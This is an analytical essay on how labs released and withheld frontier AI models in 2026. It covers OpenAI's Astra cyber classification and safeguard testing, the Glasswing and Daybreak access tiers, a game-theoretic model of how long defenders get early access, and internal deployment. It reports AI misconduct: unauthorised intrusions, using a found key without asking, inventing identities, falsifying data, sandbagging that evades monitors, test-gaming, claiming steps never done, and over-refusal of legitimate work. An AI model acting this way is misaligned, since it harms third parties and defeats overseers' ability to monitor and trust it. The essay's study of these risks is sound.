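On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its then-unreleased model Astra had Critical cyber abilities. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes tighter rules for the company's own work on the model, including isolated test environments, limited network access, encryption of the weights and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet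 meet the new security requirements.

This was less than the complete halt that the framework described. OpenAI could answer that it had not yet confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level, and that the new requirements supplied the missing standard. But it wrote that standard while it was already developing the model, and outsiders had no earlier text to check it against.

OpenAI had already stopped some training for another reason. In July, OpenAI models under test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release. On 18 August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was a lot of work with Astra. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research".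 The same day, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. It seems to have released Astra before publishing the new version.

Monitoring was one of the larger costs. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which also read the model's actions and reasoning. The most urgent alerts go to staff, who are expected to pause the work if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring took about 20% as much compute as the activity being monitored. The proportion varied a lot between kinds of work.

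On 1 September OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, its first model at that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and the system card describe the evidence. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Staff did not trust the result because Astra might have read about those flaws during training. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used another published flaw that it remembered. OpenAI then built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and found two previously unknown flaws.

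OpenAI's security experts then had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra built a working attack on the browser in 29 hours, but the experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to break the official version. It broke the operating system in no more than 12 hours.

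Tests by Irregular, an outside security company, gave less dramatic results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but never succeeded against a fully hardened target. OpenAI reached a more alarming conclusion than it would have drawn from Irregular's tests alone, although a company judging its own product might be expected to lean the other way. Although the designation was a burden, it may also help OpenAI sell defensive cybersecurity by giving it a reputation for hacking skill. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, reported that OpenAI sees those sales as a critical source of revenue.

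On 3 September OpenAI released Astra to a limited number of organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers and API developers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. At first, only a small group of testers could use its strongest cyber abilities. The release began 27 days after the first warning. A spokesperson told Forlini that the delay had lasted "a certain number of weeks", including the earlier pause.

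### How well the safeguards held up

OpenAI's main figure for Astra's safeguards was that the model refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other AI models generated these requests as jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into giving help it should refuse. Refusal rates on ordinary users' requests would be very different.

The comparison favours Astra because, as the system card explains, the attacking models had been instructed to get past OpenAI's earlier models, so those were bound to do badly. To check that Astra had not just learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacking model that it had not used in Astra's training. This makes the 91.5% a more believable measure of Astra, but does not make the test fairer to GPT-5.6 Sol.

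The other 8.5% of attacks worked, as Forlini pointed out, and an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 0.59). Real attempts are not independent, because a model that resists one trick may resist similar ones. The 8.5% figure also excludes the filters and monitoring that OpenAI adds in the product, which attackers have to get past.

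Tests of the whole system went better. Four private companies tried to break it. They had more information than an ordinary attacker would, including which layer had blocked each attempt, but none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that got the system to help with attacks, and the company added defences against them. One part of that search used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip.

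Stronger safeguards also block more harmless work. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. OpenAI warned users that its systems would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks that had little to do with security. Users of ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, might be able to review a paused task and continue it, but a task sent through the API would stop. OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguards would disrupt work more at launch than it wanted in the long run.

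OpenAI also had to show that Astra would not do harm on its own. It took 54,218 tasks that employees had given to Codex and simulated how Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol would have continued them. A monitor flagged 34 serious cases of unauthorised behaviour by Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, Astra found a secret key and used it to read messages without asking. In another test, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier target they were not supposed to touch. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked that target in 55% of trials, and Astra never did.

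The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, got a more worrying result from a similar test. It gave Astra difficult hacking problems in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 trials, Astra attacked outside software projects that were not part of the task, sometimes inventing identities to win their developers' trust. When the instructions ruled out internet access more clearly, it did so in 2 of 500 trials. Astra often noted that its surroundings might be simulated, so the institute could not tell whether it would do the same in the real world. The test, which was designed outside OpenAI, found a kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests had not.

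### What the tests can miss

OpenAI treats the result of any single test of ability as a lower bound, because better tools or instructions may later get more out of the model. The tests can also be faulty. While working on Astra, OpenAI retired a test in which the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. The model was not supposed to know how many were correct, but some unfinished versions of it worked out from a label in the test's software that only one was.

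Setting the marks is hard too. OpenAI introduced three new biology tests for the Critical level and based their preliminary marks on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored below all three. Nobody has seen enough models at the Critical level to know whether the marks are too high. If they are, Astra's result is less reassuring than it looks. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* and found no stable scientific consensus. They also warned that some of the labs' new safety practices do not fit well with established risk management and may undermine it.

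More fundamentally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long Astra was allowed to reason, its reasoning included a statement that it was being tested. The figure for an older model, GPT-5.5, was 28% at the lower reasoning setting. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on purpose and conceal this, the company's monitors often failed to detect it. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch such behaviour, though it had no evidence that Astra was doing this unprompted.

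OpenAI released Astra even though it found the model harder to monitor than the one before. It argued that monitoring was less necessary because Astra broke fewer rules in tests. But if the model can tell when it is being tested, good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. OpenAI partly addressed this by leaving out every simulated coding task in which Astra or GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested. On the remaining tasks, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This helps only if a model that recognises a test also mentions it in its reasoning.

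### How long the testers had

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the testing, that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Some testers reportedly had less than a week with a new model, while testers of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had six months. One GPT-4 tester said that some of the model's dangerous abilities were found only two months into the work. OpenAI said that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it, and that it tested models thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

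The Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI updated a few days later, fits that answer. OpenAI wrote in it that it could now release better models more often, and so needed tests that could keep up, with occasional slower studies to confirm them. Automation can shorten an existing test, but it saves less time when somebody has to think of a danger that no test covers yet. Labs bring in outsiders largely to find such dangers.

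Outside testers still had little time in 2026. Apollo Research had three days with a nearly finished version of Astra, including only two days of fast access to a version that showed its reasoning. It found very little misbehaviour. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo warned that low rates like these were not substantial evidence about Astra either way, because the model so often recognised the tests and the testing time was so short. UK AISI also had limited time and could not finish its tests of how easily Astra might escape monitoring while working as an agent, the setting where monitoring matters most.

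OpenAI's staff had more time than the outsiders, including at least the 27 days between the first warning and the release. The outsiders were least thorough in examining whether anyone could still monitor Astra, the question about it that troubled OpenAI most.

### A startup's launch decision

The two founders in the dentist example also set a threshold in advance, five of ten clinics willing to pay, and judge their own results. They can use a much lighter process because their mistakes do little harm. If the software sends a reminder to the wrong patients, a clinic complains, the founders fix the fault that afternoon, and at worst they lose a customer. Waiting another month to look for such faults would probably hurt them more than the faults would, so Graham's advice to release early suits them.

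A lab can often repair its product as fast as a startup can, by tightening a filter or cutting off a customer. But it cannot undo an attack that happened before the repair, or take back what an attacker has already learned from the model about a software flaw. The victims may never have used the product.

Some invented figures show how this changes the decision. Suppose the dentists' software has a 30% chance of a fault that would cost $2,000 to fix, and a month's delay would lose $5,000 in sales. Even if the delay were certain to remove the fault, it would save only $600 on average, so the founders should launch. Now suppose a lab would lose $500 million by waiting a month, and misuse of its model could cause $200 billion in damage. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that damage by more than a quarter of a percentage point. No test described here can measure a probability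 that small, so the lab has to rely on judgement. The lab would also bear the whole cost of the delay but only part of the damage, which gives it a reason to launch earlier than the public would want.

The process is much lighter when a new model is no more dangerous than an old one. On 22 September, 19 days after Astra, OpenAI released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It judged both High rather than Critical in cyber ability, and reused the safeguards it had built for GPT-5.6. It did not run the Critical biology tests on Luna, because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every test for the High level.

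## Staged release to widening groups of users

OpenAI's release of Astra in September 2026 was a staged release. In a staged release, a lab makes a model available in steps, each time to more users or with more abilities. OpenAI had used the term in 2019 for its release of GPT-2, a much weaker model, but the steps were different.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

GPT-2 could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of believable prose, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. In February 2019 the company published only the smallest of the four versions it had trained, with 124 million weights. It published the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November.

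OpenAI spent those nine months studying the risks, partly by giving outside researchers early access to the larger versions. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported the results in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could tune the model to write propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, but thought the detector too unreliable to use alone. It also looked for misuse of the versions it had already published and found no strong evidence of it.

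The credibility scores were a good reason to publish. The full model scored only 0.19 points higher than the next largest, compared with a gain of 0.65 at the step before, so by the autumn OpenAI was holding back very little. The lack of observed misuse was weaker evidence, because spammers may have gone unnoticed or been waiting for a better model. In any case, the decision was no longer OpenAI's alone, because in August two recent graduates of Brown University had published their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

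### From larger models to more users

Each step of the GPT-2 release could not be undone, because OpenAI published the weights. Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) describes an alternative in which the developer keeps the weights and lets people use the model, but restricts what they can do with it. The developer also has to stop them from getting around the restrictions by modifying or copying the model. OpenAI had already begun to do this in 2020, when it opened the GPT-3 API.

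Irene Solaiman, who had led the GPT-2 report, arranged release options on a scale in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The scale starts with fully closed models, which nobody outside the developer can use. It then moves through staged release, access through the developer's website, access through an API and downloadable weights. It ends with fully open models, whose developers also publish material such as the training data and code. More open releases make a model easier for outsiders to study but give the developer less control over its use.

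Structured access also lets a lab give different users different levels of access, and staged release has come to mean admitting more users over time. In 2019, everyone got the small version of GPT-2 and waited for the large one. Today a lab may start with a limited release, giving only selected outsiders access to its best model. Everyone else waits for a general release, open to any customer who accepts the terms, and may get a model with stronger safeguards.

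A lab can reverse steps of this kind. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues give an example in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outsiders found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, because it had published the model's weights and people were downloading them more than 3 million times a month. Anyone with a copy can keep it, share it and switch off any filters that came with it. They can also train it further to remove its refusals, as people have done with thousands of open text models. A lab that plans to publish weights can still offer the model through an API first and watch for unexpected uses while it is still able to withdraw the model.

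### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to make generally available. Its staff had used the model to find thousands of serious software flaws that the developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic set up a programme, described in its *Project Glasswing* (2026), to give the model to defenders first. It also published a 244-page system card, which *The Deferral Trap* called unusual for a model that the company did not intend to release to the public.

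Eleven outside organisations joined at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. Members could search their own code and open-source code for flaws, test finished programs without seeing the source code, and run penetration tests (practice attacks on their own systems). Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which members would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

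Anthropic described three of the early finds, all since fixed. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to that machine. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times. In Linux, Mythos Preview combined several flaws into an attack that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

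The best-known result came from Mozilla, which used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, roughly ten times as many as with Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6 (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, *The Oracle's Gambit*, 2026). Each fix protects everyone who updates the browser, whether or not they have access to Mythos.

In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It chose them based on how much damage an attack on their software could do, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). For most, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had also received access, according to a Financial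 Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

By then the first members had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic wrote that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking them, reporting them and getting them fixed. The number of flaws found therefore overstates the protection the programme had given so far. It is also a poor measure of how many attacks the programme prevented, since attackers might never have found most of the flaws.

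Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the public. It planned to try new safeguards first on a less dangerous Opus model, and in June it still knew of no developer with safeguards strong enough to release a Mythos-level model to the public. It later created the Claude Fable models for general release. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas such as hacking and biology. These safeguards can have very little effect on performance for ordinary users. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%.

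Anthropic has also kept widening access to the Mythos models, apart from an interruption ordered by the US government. In October it replaced Glasswing's single group with three levels that security teams can apply for, and moved the existing members to one called Specialized Access. Life scientists now have their own programme. The price has fallen too, to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Mythos 5.2.

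As models improve, this arrangement depends more and more on the safeguards. On one of Anthropic's hacking tests, the restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%, while Claude Opus 5.5, which is generally available, scored 67.6% with its safeguards off. Anthropic now offers the public a model that is better at hacking than one it recently restricted to vetted users, and relies on the safeguards to keep most people from using that ability.

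### OpenAI's Daybreak tiers

OpenAI disagreed with Anthropic's approach. *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), which OpenAI published the same month Glasswing launched, argued that limiting such models to a very small number of partners "misses the central challenge", because attackers would use whatever tools they could get. It proposed graduated access instead, with stricter vetting and monitoring for more powerful or permissive models.

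In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) showed how its models responded to the same request at three levels of access. A user asked for a working attack on a publicly known flaw, to check that a repair had worked. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused. For a vetted defender, the same model wrote the attack and a vulnerable server to try it on, but refused to run the attack against a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for a smaller group, also ran the attack against a live target. OpenAI had trained the Cyber model mainly to refuse less, and at that stage it was hardly better at hacking than GPT-5.5.

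OpenAI soon grouped these levels under the name Daybreak, and in August it divided access into two tiers, Blue and Red. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains that Blue removed the filters from GPT-5.6 Sol but kept its trained refusals, while Red gave access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less. In OpenAI's test using requests for advanced attack techniques, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue users, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

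So Blue made almost no difference for the most sensitive work. It was meant for more common tasks, such as studying malicious software or responding to a break-in, where the filters had been blocking legitimate users. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* quotes Alex Goller of the security company Illumio, who said Blue closed the gap that had left Hugging Face's staff unable to use frontier models while under attack.

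The rules have become more complicated with each new model. This is how OpenAI describes them now:

| | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can have it | Any customer | Approved individuals, companies and governments | Approved businesses |
| Main uses | Reviewing and repairing code | Studying malicious software, responding to attacks, checking repairs | Authorised practice attacks and research on new flaws |
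| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Normal safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Normal safeguards | Normal safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Normal safeguards | Normal safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

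Users may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, and may not resell their access or build it into products for their own customers. A contract does not guarantee approval, and approved users get fewer refusals only when they have switched Daybreak on. Security companies can apply to a separate partner programme. Approved partners may use the models in the products and services they sell, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*.

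Access has not always widened. In August OpenAI offered both tiers to approved individuals as well as organisations, but individuals can now apply only for Blue. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, at first to a small number of approved customers, as Shao reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026). By then OpenAI's policy, at least for its most dangerous model, was close to the one it had criticised in April, and Anthropic had adopted tiers.

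Daybreak's users and OpenAI's own researchers have found many flaws as well. These include a 23-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, five in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript and more than ten in the software behind Safari (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Two days before a hacking contest in Berlin, Mozilla fixed a Firefox flaw found with GPT-5.5, and five of the six teams that had planned to attack Firefox there withdrew. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find over 400 flaws that could give an attacker greater control of a machine, all in the core of a popular operating system.

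OpenAI has also put money and people into repairing flaws. Its *Daybreak* (2026) cites research showing that in 94% of the widely used open-source projects studied, fewer than ten developers had written over 90% of a year's new code. Such small teams can be overwhelmed by reports, many of them false alarms. In a programme called Patch the Planet, OpenAI pays security experts to check each flaw and its repair before passing them on. In the first five days, the experts found hundreds of possible problems, and the projects adopted dozens of repairs.

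Mozilla fixed the 271 flaws that Mythos Preview found in Firefox. Months later, GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in the browser that Mozilla rated as high severity, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). Some may have been in newer code, but one round of early access evidently does not remove every serious flaw from a program, so defenders will probably need early access to each much stronger model.

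### How this differs from a startup's beta test

Startups also release products to a few users first, in a beta test. The two founders in the dentist example might give their reminder software to ten clinics to see whether receptionists can use it and whether the clinics will pay. They want typical clinics so they can learn how other clinics will respond. They would not check whether someone could use the software to cause serious harm.

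Anthropic instead chose Glasswing's members because they were unusual. A company whose software runs on 100 million people's machines can protect far more people than a typical customer can. The delay also gave members time to fix their own products, whereas a startup uses a beta test to fix the product it is testing before releasing it to everyone.

But labs do learn some of what a startup would. Security researchers complained that GPT-5.5-Cyber kept refusing legitimate work. OpenAI listened to these early users and improved the product, as Ries would have advised. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed only 57.3% of a set of requests, while GPT-5.6-Cyber later completed 95.0% of the same set. Charging for Mythos Preview after the free credits ran out also gave Anthropic some evidence of demand, although a bank that has just learned of thousands of new flaws may pay for reasons that most customers don't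 have.

A beta test fails if the founders learn nothing from it. Glasswing could fail even if Anthropic learned a great deal, because members might not repair the flaws before attackers found them. The decision about when to admit more users therefore depends mainly on how long repairs take.

### A model of how long to wait

Landolt and colleagues treat the release decision as a Stackelberg game, where one player commits to a choice and the others respond. The lab moves first by choosing a window W, the number of rounds in which only defenders have its new model and attackers have to use the previous one. If W is 0, the lab releases the model to everyone at the same time. The lab can also impose an embargo, which keeps both sides on the previous model for the whole game.

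Each round lasts a week, and each side can attempt one step on one flaw. An attacker has to find the flaw and build a working attack. A defender has to find the flaw, write a patch (a repair to the software), test it and ship it to users. Every attempt succeeds with a fixed probability that depends on the AI model, except shipping, which always takes one round. These are the probabilities per round for the two latest models in the paper:

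| Step | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw (either side) | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Build an attack | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Write a patch | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Test the patch | 0.29 | 0.37 |

If a step succeeds with probability p in each round, it takes 1/p rounds on average. A step with a probability of 0.25, for example, takes four. To get the expected time for a whole sequence, add up 1/p for its steps. With Mythos on both sides, the times are:

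Attackers: 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7.1 rounds

Defenders: 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 ≈ 10.2 rounds

The attackers are ready about three weeks before the defenders ship a patch. Now suppose that only the defenders have Mythos. They still need 10.2 rounds, but attackers using Opus 4.6 need longer:

Attackers: 1/0.22 + 1/0.14 ≈ 11.7 rounds

The defenders now finish first, by about a week and a half.

The same calculation shows why Landolt and colleagues think that giving everyone a better model does not help defenders. With Opus 4.6 on both sides, attackers need 11.7 rounds and defenders 13.2, so attackers lead by 1.5. Mythos makes both sides faster but doubles that lead, because it improves attack-building more than any other step. Landolt and colleagues attribute the attackers' lead to the defenders' longer sequence of steps, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because their own figures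 for GPT-4o, from 2024, put defenders ahead, at 34.7 rounds to the attackers' 39.3. Defenders have always had more steps, and they fell behind only as models became better at building attacks.

Machines remain at risk after a patch ships because companies take about 63 days on average to install it, so in the game another ninth of the machines become safe each week. Attackers can also compare the patched program with the old one and build an attack from the changes. This takes them 3.4 rounds on average with Mythos, when fewer than 40% of machines have the patch, and 5.9 rounds with Opus 4.6, when about 65% do. Early access therefore helps even after a patch is out.

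The lab's payoff is the defenders' welfare minus a penalty for delay. An attack on an unpatched flaw lowers the defenders' welfare by 1 unit per round, and the delay penalty is 0.05 per round. With two flaws to repair, the best window for Mythos is 24 rounds, or about 168 days. Compared with releasing the model to everyone at once, this raises the defenders' welfare by 3.48 units, incurs a delay penalty of 1.2 and lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. With one flaw, the best window is about 12 rounds. A defender can work on only one flaw at a time, so a second flaw roughly doubles the work.

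### How far to trust the 24 weeks

Landolt and colleagues used estimated probabilities, not measured ones, from a panel of five experts, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, all played by the language model GPT-5.1. The panel based its estimates of how often each step would succeed in a week on test results and system cards. To allow for the panel's disagreements, they redrew the probabilities 150 times for each new model. Some period of early access came out best in 80% to 95% of the draws. But five roles played by the same model are likely to share its mistakes, and disagreement between them cannot reveal those.

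The panel's estimates may be too slow. By its figures, an attacker with Mythos would need about seven weeks to find a flaw and build an attack, but OpenAI's Astra, a later model, built a working attack on a browser in 29 hours. The comparison is not exact, because OpenAI's experts had better resources than most criminals. Still, no step in the game can take less than a week, even if an AI model could do it overnight.

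The cost of delay is even less certain. Landolt and colleagues tried a range of costs on two invented models to see where an intermediate window was best, then chose 0.05 from inside that range, so it is unsurprising that an intermediate window was also best for Mythos. At three times that cost, a 24-round window would be worse than immediate release, since the delay would cost 3.6 units and save only 3.48. A shorter window could still be worthwhile, and some early access remained best for Mythos at every cost they tried. They therefore make a much stronger case for giving defenders a head start than for making it 24 weeks long.

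Landolt and colleagues also assume that the lab cares as much about a dollar of damage to defenders as about a dollar of its own. A real lab bears only part of the damage, and if it counted less than about a third of the defenders' gain, it would prefer immediate release to the 24-week window. They recognise this problem and suggest studying ways to bring the lab's incentives closer to the public's.

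The game also leaves out rival labs. In it, attackers get a better model only when the lab releases one, but in June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as strong as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. If a rival released one without good safeguards three months into Anthropic's window, the rest of the window would no longer protect anyone.

When Landolt and colleagues varied the probabilities, those for writing and testing patches mattered most for the defenders' welfare. This result should hold despite most of the doubts above, and Anthropic and OpenAI reached the same conclusion from their own programmes, where repairs have become the bottleneck. A lab that wants a shorter delay may achieve more by helping defenders to patch faster than by giving them a better model for finding flaws.

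### Objections to choosing the first users

When a lab chooses who gets a model first, it gives those users an advantage over their competitors. JPMorganChase could search its systems with Mythos Preview months before most other banks. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security software, got a powerful tool that smaller competitors lacked. The game leaves out this problem because it treats all defenders as a single player, as if they all had the same access.

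Anthropic answers that it chose organisations whose security matters to many other people, and that it intends to admit far more. In June it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such models. It has since announced $35 million in credits for groups that help open-source developers, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Anthropic's answer is good for Mozilla or the Linux Foundation, whose repairs are free to everyone, but weaker for a bank, whose repairs mostly protect the bank and its customers.

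OpenAI responded by admitting more defenders sooner. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI's answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* described its programme as more open than Anthropic's but still carefully restricted. OpenAI also planned to reach small hospitals, schools and water companies through security firms, because many of them could not run such a model themselves. This would protect more organisations, but also make the chosen security firms more valuable.

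Admitting more users also increases the risk that access will leak. When OpenAI launched Daybreak, a few unauthorised parties had already gained access to Mythos, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev. If each organisation independently had a one in a thousand chance of leaking access in a given month, the chance of at least one leak that month would be about 5% with 50 organisations and about 18% with 200.

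Both labs try to make leaks of access less likely and easier to detect. Anthropic requires security checks before granting access and by default keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to look for misuse. OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to have physical security keys since September, and it accepts API requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from internet addresses approved in advance. A lab can cut off an intruder, but the intruder will still know about any flaws already found.

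Vetting users does not control how the model itself behaves. OpenAI acknowledges that a model with fewer safeguards may take harmful actions, as its models did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test with the usual safeguards off. OpenAI says in *GPT‑6 Cyber* that it trained the model of that name to stay within the limits researchers set. It also advises Daybreak users to run such models in isolated environments. Goller welcomed that advice but noted that customers must enforce those limits on their own systems.

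## Models kept inside the lab

A lab can also finish a model and withhold it from the public. It often still uses the model for real work inside the lab, which is called internal deployment.

A lab can benefit from an unreleased model by having it write code, run experiments and produce training data for the next one. Most startups, by contrast, would have no reason to withhold a working product. If the founders in the dentist example kept their reminder software to themselves, they would earn no money from it and learn nothing more about clinics.

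### Why labs withhold models

In the best-known case of a lab withholding a model as dangerous, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview on its own judgement, outside its formal system of thresholds. It stated in the model's system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the decision and that the overall risk of catastrophe was still low.

Google's early chatbots are the standard example of a company protecting its reputation. Google announced a conversational model called LaMDA in May 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT, but did not open it to the general public. Two of the engineers behind it left that year and founded their own chatbot company. CNBC reported that in December 2022, soon after ChatGPT's success, Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that the company had been cautious because it risked more reputational damage from wrong answers than a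 small startup did. Two months later, Google's first advertisement for its Bard chatbot contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Graham's advice to release early suits unknown companies because they have little reputation to lose.

Cost is harder to document as a reason for keeping a model inside the lab. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, reported in December 2024 that Anthropic had trained a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, and kept it back because running it for customers did not make economic sense. According to that account, Anthropic used it to improve the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote the next month that no larger model had been involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the case is doubtful. GPT-4.5 is a firmer example, although OpenAI did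 release it. Less than two months later, the company announced that it would remove the model from its API because the newer GPT-4.1 did similar work for far less money.

The fourth reason is that the lab wants the model for its own research. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, partly because it did not want to speed up the race between labs by showing what the model could do. It released Claude in March 2023, after other companies had released chatbots of nearly the same quality. More recently, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company described a model it calls Model 2 as one of many exploratory versions that it trains without meaning to release. Anthropic's staff still use it heavily.

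A lab may have several of these reasons at once, and outsiders can rarely tell which one was decisive. Citing danger also makes a lab look better than citing cost or disappointing results. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) reported that when OpenAI paused some training in August 2026, some internet users wondered whether labs would start blaming safety for training runs that had gone badly. They had no evidence that OpenAI had done so, but they were right that a safety pause and a failed run would look much the same from outside.

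### How a new model reaches the staff

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview describes internal deployment in unusual detail. With earlier models, staff could start using a new version as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Mythos Preview improved so much during training that Anthropic restricted the first usable version for 24 hours. During that time, only a small group could try it, and nobody could run it in the internal tools that let a model act on the company's systems.

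During those 24 hours, specialists ran about a dozen sets of checks at the same time. They replayed a week of requests that staff had made to coding agents and watched how the new model handled them. Security experts tried to get it to steal its own weights, and other testers looked for signs that it was deliberately doing badly in tests of dangerous abilities. The team then wrote a single recommendation, which research leaders reviewed. Anthropic opened the model to its staff on 24 February 2026.

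The testers had found no evidence of consistent harmful goals, but the model was better than its predecessor at carrying out side tasks without being detected by a monitor, and it sometimes claimed to have performed steps it had not. Anthropic later concluded that the review had missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only after staff had begun to use the model. Such behaviour is rare and tends to come up in long tasks, and a small group cannot run enough of those in a day. Internal deployment is therefore partly a test, which the lab runs on its own code and computers.

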